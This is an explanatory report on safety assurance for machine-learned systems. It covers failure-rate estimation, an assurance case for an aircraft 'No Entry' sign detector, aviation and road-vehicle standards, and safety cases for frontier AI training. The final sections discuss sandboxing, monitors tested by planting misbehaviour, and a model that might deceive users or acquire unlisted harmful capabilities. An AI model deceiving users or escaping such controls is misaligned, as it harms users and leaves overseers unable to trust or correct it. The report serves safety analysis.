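The sampled photographs have to represent the conditions the car will meet, and the certificate doesn't cover anything outside the stated range. Random alterations may also miss a narrow set of images on which the detector fails badly. The test starts from photographs that the detector gets right and measures how easily noise spoils the answer, so it doesn't count a pedestrian whom the detector misses in a clear photograph.

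An average failure rate can also hide conditions in which a model fails often. Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians in normal weather and 20% in heavy rain, and it rains heavily 2% of the time. The overall rate is only about 1.4%. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) propose keeping a separate estimate for each combination of conditions, such as rain at night, and weighting each estimate by how often that combination occurs. This also reveals which combinations have too little data. The method still assumes that the failure rate is roughly constant within each combination, which may not hold, because "rain at night" covers both a drizzle under street lights and a storm on a country lane.

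### An assurance case for one narrow component

A failure rate per image means little until someone connects it to harm. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) connects the two for a system that warns pilots when their aircraft is taxiing towards a "No Entry" sign. The system uses a learned model to detect the sign in camera images. The pilots are still supposed to see the sign themselves, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure. The safety analysis allows the model to cause a missing warning on at most 2 in 10,000 taxi runs.

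The aircraft may be taxiing at 30 knots, and the system must recognise the sign from up to 85 metres away. Three seconds of reaction time and the braking itself use up about 66 metres, which leaves roughly 1.2 seconds to find the sign. The system examines 12 images and gives a warning if the model finds the sign in at least six. If the model misses the sign in each image with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of no warning is the chance of seven or more misses:

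Σ (from *i* = 7 to 12) C(12, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(12 − *i*)

Here C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. The result stays within the limit as long as *p* is no more than about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which means the system would fail to warn on about 1 run in 20,000. So a model that misses the sign in one image out of ten could, in principle, be part of a fairly reliable warning system. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality to calculate that measuring the model's miss rate closely enough takes at least 26,393 independent images.

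An assurance case sets out such reasoning so that other people can attack it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, divide it into claims, arguments and evidence. They also want developers to search for *defeaters*, which are reasons why the case might fail. A short case for the sign detector could look like this:

| Part | For the sign detector |
|---|---|
| **Claim** | When there is a "No Entry" sign ahead, the model causes a missing warning on at most 2 in 10,000 taxi runs |
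| **Argument** | The system needs only 6 sightings in 12 images, so a miss rate of at most 10% per image is low enough |
| **Evidence** | The model missed fewer than 10% of signs in 26,393 varied test images |
| **Most likely defeater** | The 12 images in a run are not independent |

Whatever hides the sign in one image will probably hide it in the next, as with the pedestrian detector in fog. Suppose the model comfortably passes by missing only 5% of the test images, but low sun blinds the camera throughout one run in 100. The system will then fail to warn on at least 1% of runs, 50 times the limit.

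Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent. He defends the formula as a way to set requirements and says developers must use realistic, connected images to check whether the model meets them. This is reasonable, but it means the evidence in the table doesn't support the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby call this an undercutting defeater, because the evidence can be accurate and still fail to establish the claim. A rebutting defeater would be evidence that the claim is false, such as a recording of 12 missed images in a row.

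The developers could fix the case by testing whole runs. By the 3/*n* rule, 15,000 independent runs without a missing warning would support the claim with 95% confidence. An airline could collect these by putting cameras on ordinary flights, with the warnings switched off. However, 50 runs past the same sign on the same afternoon wouldn't count as 50 independent runs.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest judging evidence by how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. One measure they discuss is:

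(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*))

P(*e* | *c*) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. The score runs from 0 for useless evidence to 1 for decisive evidence. Suppose a good model would pass the test on single images 95% of the time, and a model blinded by low sun would pass 90% of the time. That test scores 0.03. A model with a tenth of the allowed rate of missing warnings would complete 15,000 runs without one 74% of the time, while a model that exceeds the limit would do so less than 5% of the time. This second test scores at least 0.87. Bloomfield and Rushby generally prefer ratings such as "low" and "high" to invented probabilities, but even rough numbers show which test to run.

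Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, reviewed 46 papers and found that people often document such objections, called defeaters, poorly and inconsistently. They propose a standard card that records who raised an objection, which version of the system it concerns, where it applies and what risk remains. A card about low sun would remind the airline to recheck the case before using the system in northern Norway.

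A regulator would need more than Pai's calculation to accept the case for the sign detector. The calculation assumes that the camera works and that nothing else at the airport looks like a "No Entry" sign, and it leaves out false alarms.

### What the standards ask for

Several organisations have written standards or guidance for learned components. In aviation, EASA published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024 and proposed its first detailed rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the industry, are preparing a joint standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. In 2026, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* still described it as forthcoming.

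Both EASA's guidance and the draft standard use a "W-shaped" process, which joins two traditional development cycles. Developers first write the requirements, collect the data, and train and check the model. They then rebuild the model on the aircraft's computer and check it again. Valot and colleagues report that both documents cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before release. Both are also limited to models whose failure would be minor or major (levels D and C), so neither offers an approved route for a learned model whose failure could bring down an airliner.

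| Document | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| **EASA concept paper** | Issue 2, March 2024; proposed rules followed in November 2025 | Limits on error with new data; stable behaviour across the operating conditions, including unusual cases |
| **SAE ARP6983 / ED-324** | Draft | A documented process from requirements and data to a faithful copy of the model in the aircraft |
| **ISO/PAS 8800**, for road vehicles | Published December 2024 | Safety requirements for the AI component, control of its data, a safety argument, and monitoring in use |
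| **ISO/IEC TR 5469**, for any industry | Report published January 2024; a technical specification, TS 22440, is the planned successor | Sorting AI components by how far existing safety standards can apply to them |
| **UL 4600**, for autonomous vehicles | First published April 2020; third edition March 2023 | A safety case for the whole vehicle, and measurements in use that could show it is wrong |
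| **AMLAS**, from the University of York | Published 2021 | An assurance case for the model, built in six stages from its safety role to its deployment |

Researchers have fitted a runway-sign classifier to conventional processes at level C, the highest level that the two aviation documents cover. This is a research result about compatibility, and a manufacturer would still need approval for a particular aircraft. Collision avoidance may be able to reach a higher level with a safety net.

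Most of these documents specify what developers should argue about but let them choose the numbers. UL 4600, for example, doesn't set a maximum crash rate. Levy and Perl complain that no major AI regulation, including the EU's AI Act, defines acceptable risk as a number, so a developer can produce the required paperwork without showing that failures are rare enough. Legislators could easily write a number into the law, but for the rarest failures the regulator would also need a practical test of whether a model met it, and the braking example suggests that none exists yet.

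### Safety cases for general-purpose models

A general-purpose model such as the one behind a chatbot has no single job, but AI companies have started to write safety cases for such models too. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing to train their most advanced models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, also covers later stages, with reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and then to public release.

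In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the journalist 卜 describes how OpenAI's September guidelines work. The safety case covers the model's training, the sandbox that isolates it from other computers, and the system that monitors it. Someone from another team looks for holes in the case and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team has to respond. The senior reviewers include the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto the training run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, training stops automatically. If someone finds a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company starts a plan to pause all affected runs.

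This approach borrows some discipline from older industries. The dissenting report is an organised search for defeaters, which are reasons the safety case might be wrong, and under the pause plan new evidence can overturn the case. Writing down in advance why a training run should be safe also lets people find out later which assumption was wrong. None of this requires a complete theory of how the model works.

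Its value depends heavily on whether people feel free to object. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, including Jasmine Wang, who had helped lead its safety-case programme. In their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak openly and to work with outside experts. This is their side of a dispute, but a dissenting report by someone who fears for their job is worth little. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, also left and argued that AI laboratories should operate like nuclear power plants. The operator of a nuclear plant has to convince an outside regulator as well as its own managers.

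Sceptics can object that even honest, independent reviewers would have no specification to argue from. The sign detector's case begins with a sign, a warning and a limit of 2 in 10,000, whereas a case for a general-purpose model begins with a claim such as "this training run will not cause serious harm". To support that claim, the developers have to list the ways the model could cause harm and argue that they have dealt with each one. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that this argument is sound only if there is also evidence that the list is complete. Aircraft engineers can work through a fixed set of functions and ask how each could fail, but a model that gets better at finding security flaws during training may acquire ways to do harm that nobody had listed at the start. OpenAI concedes much of this when it says that new complexity at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour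 of aviation or nuclear power.

Confidence in such a case is also hard to quantify. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett and colleagues used Bloomfield and Rushby's method to try to quantify confidence in an argument that a model isn't capable enough to give dangerous help with cyberattacks. They found the numbers hard to justify, though trying to produce them improved the argument. To make the estimates easier to reproduce, they had a panel of language models judge the lowest-level claims.

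Small changes in how sure reviewers are of each claim can greatly change the odds that a whole safety case is right. If a case depends on ten independent claims and reviewers are 95% sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. If they should have been only 80% sure, the chance is about 11%. Weather forecasters can learn to tell 80% from 95% because they see thousands of outcomes, but nobody has a comparable record for claims about new AI models.

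Some parts of a safety case are much easier to support than others. The claim "The sandbox has no connection to the internet" concerns conventional software and hardware, which engineers can inspect and hire people to try to break. Engineers can also plant known kinds of misbehaviour and count how many a monitor catches. There is no comparable test for the claim "The model will not deceive its users when it has something to gain". A safety case for a general-purpose model is therefore most convincing when it depends least on the model's own good behaviour. A reviewer could reasonably accept a case for training a model in a sealed sandbox but reject one for releasing it, because release removes the sandbox.
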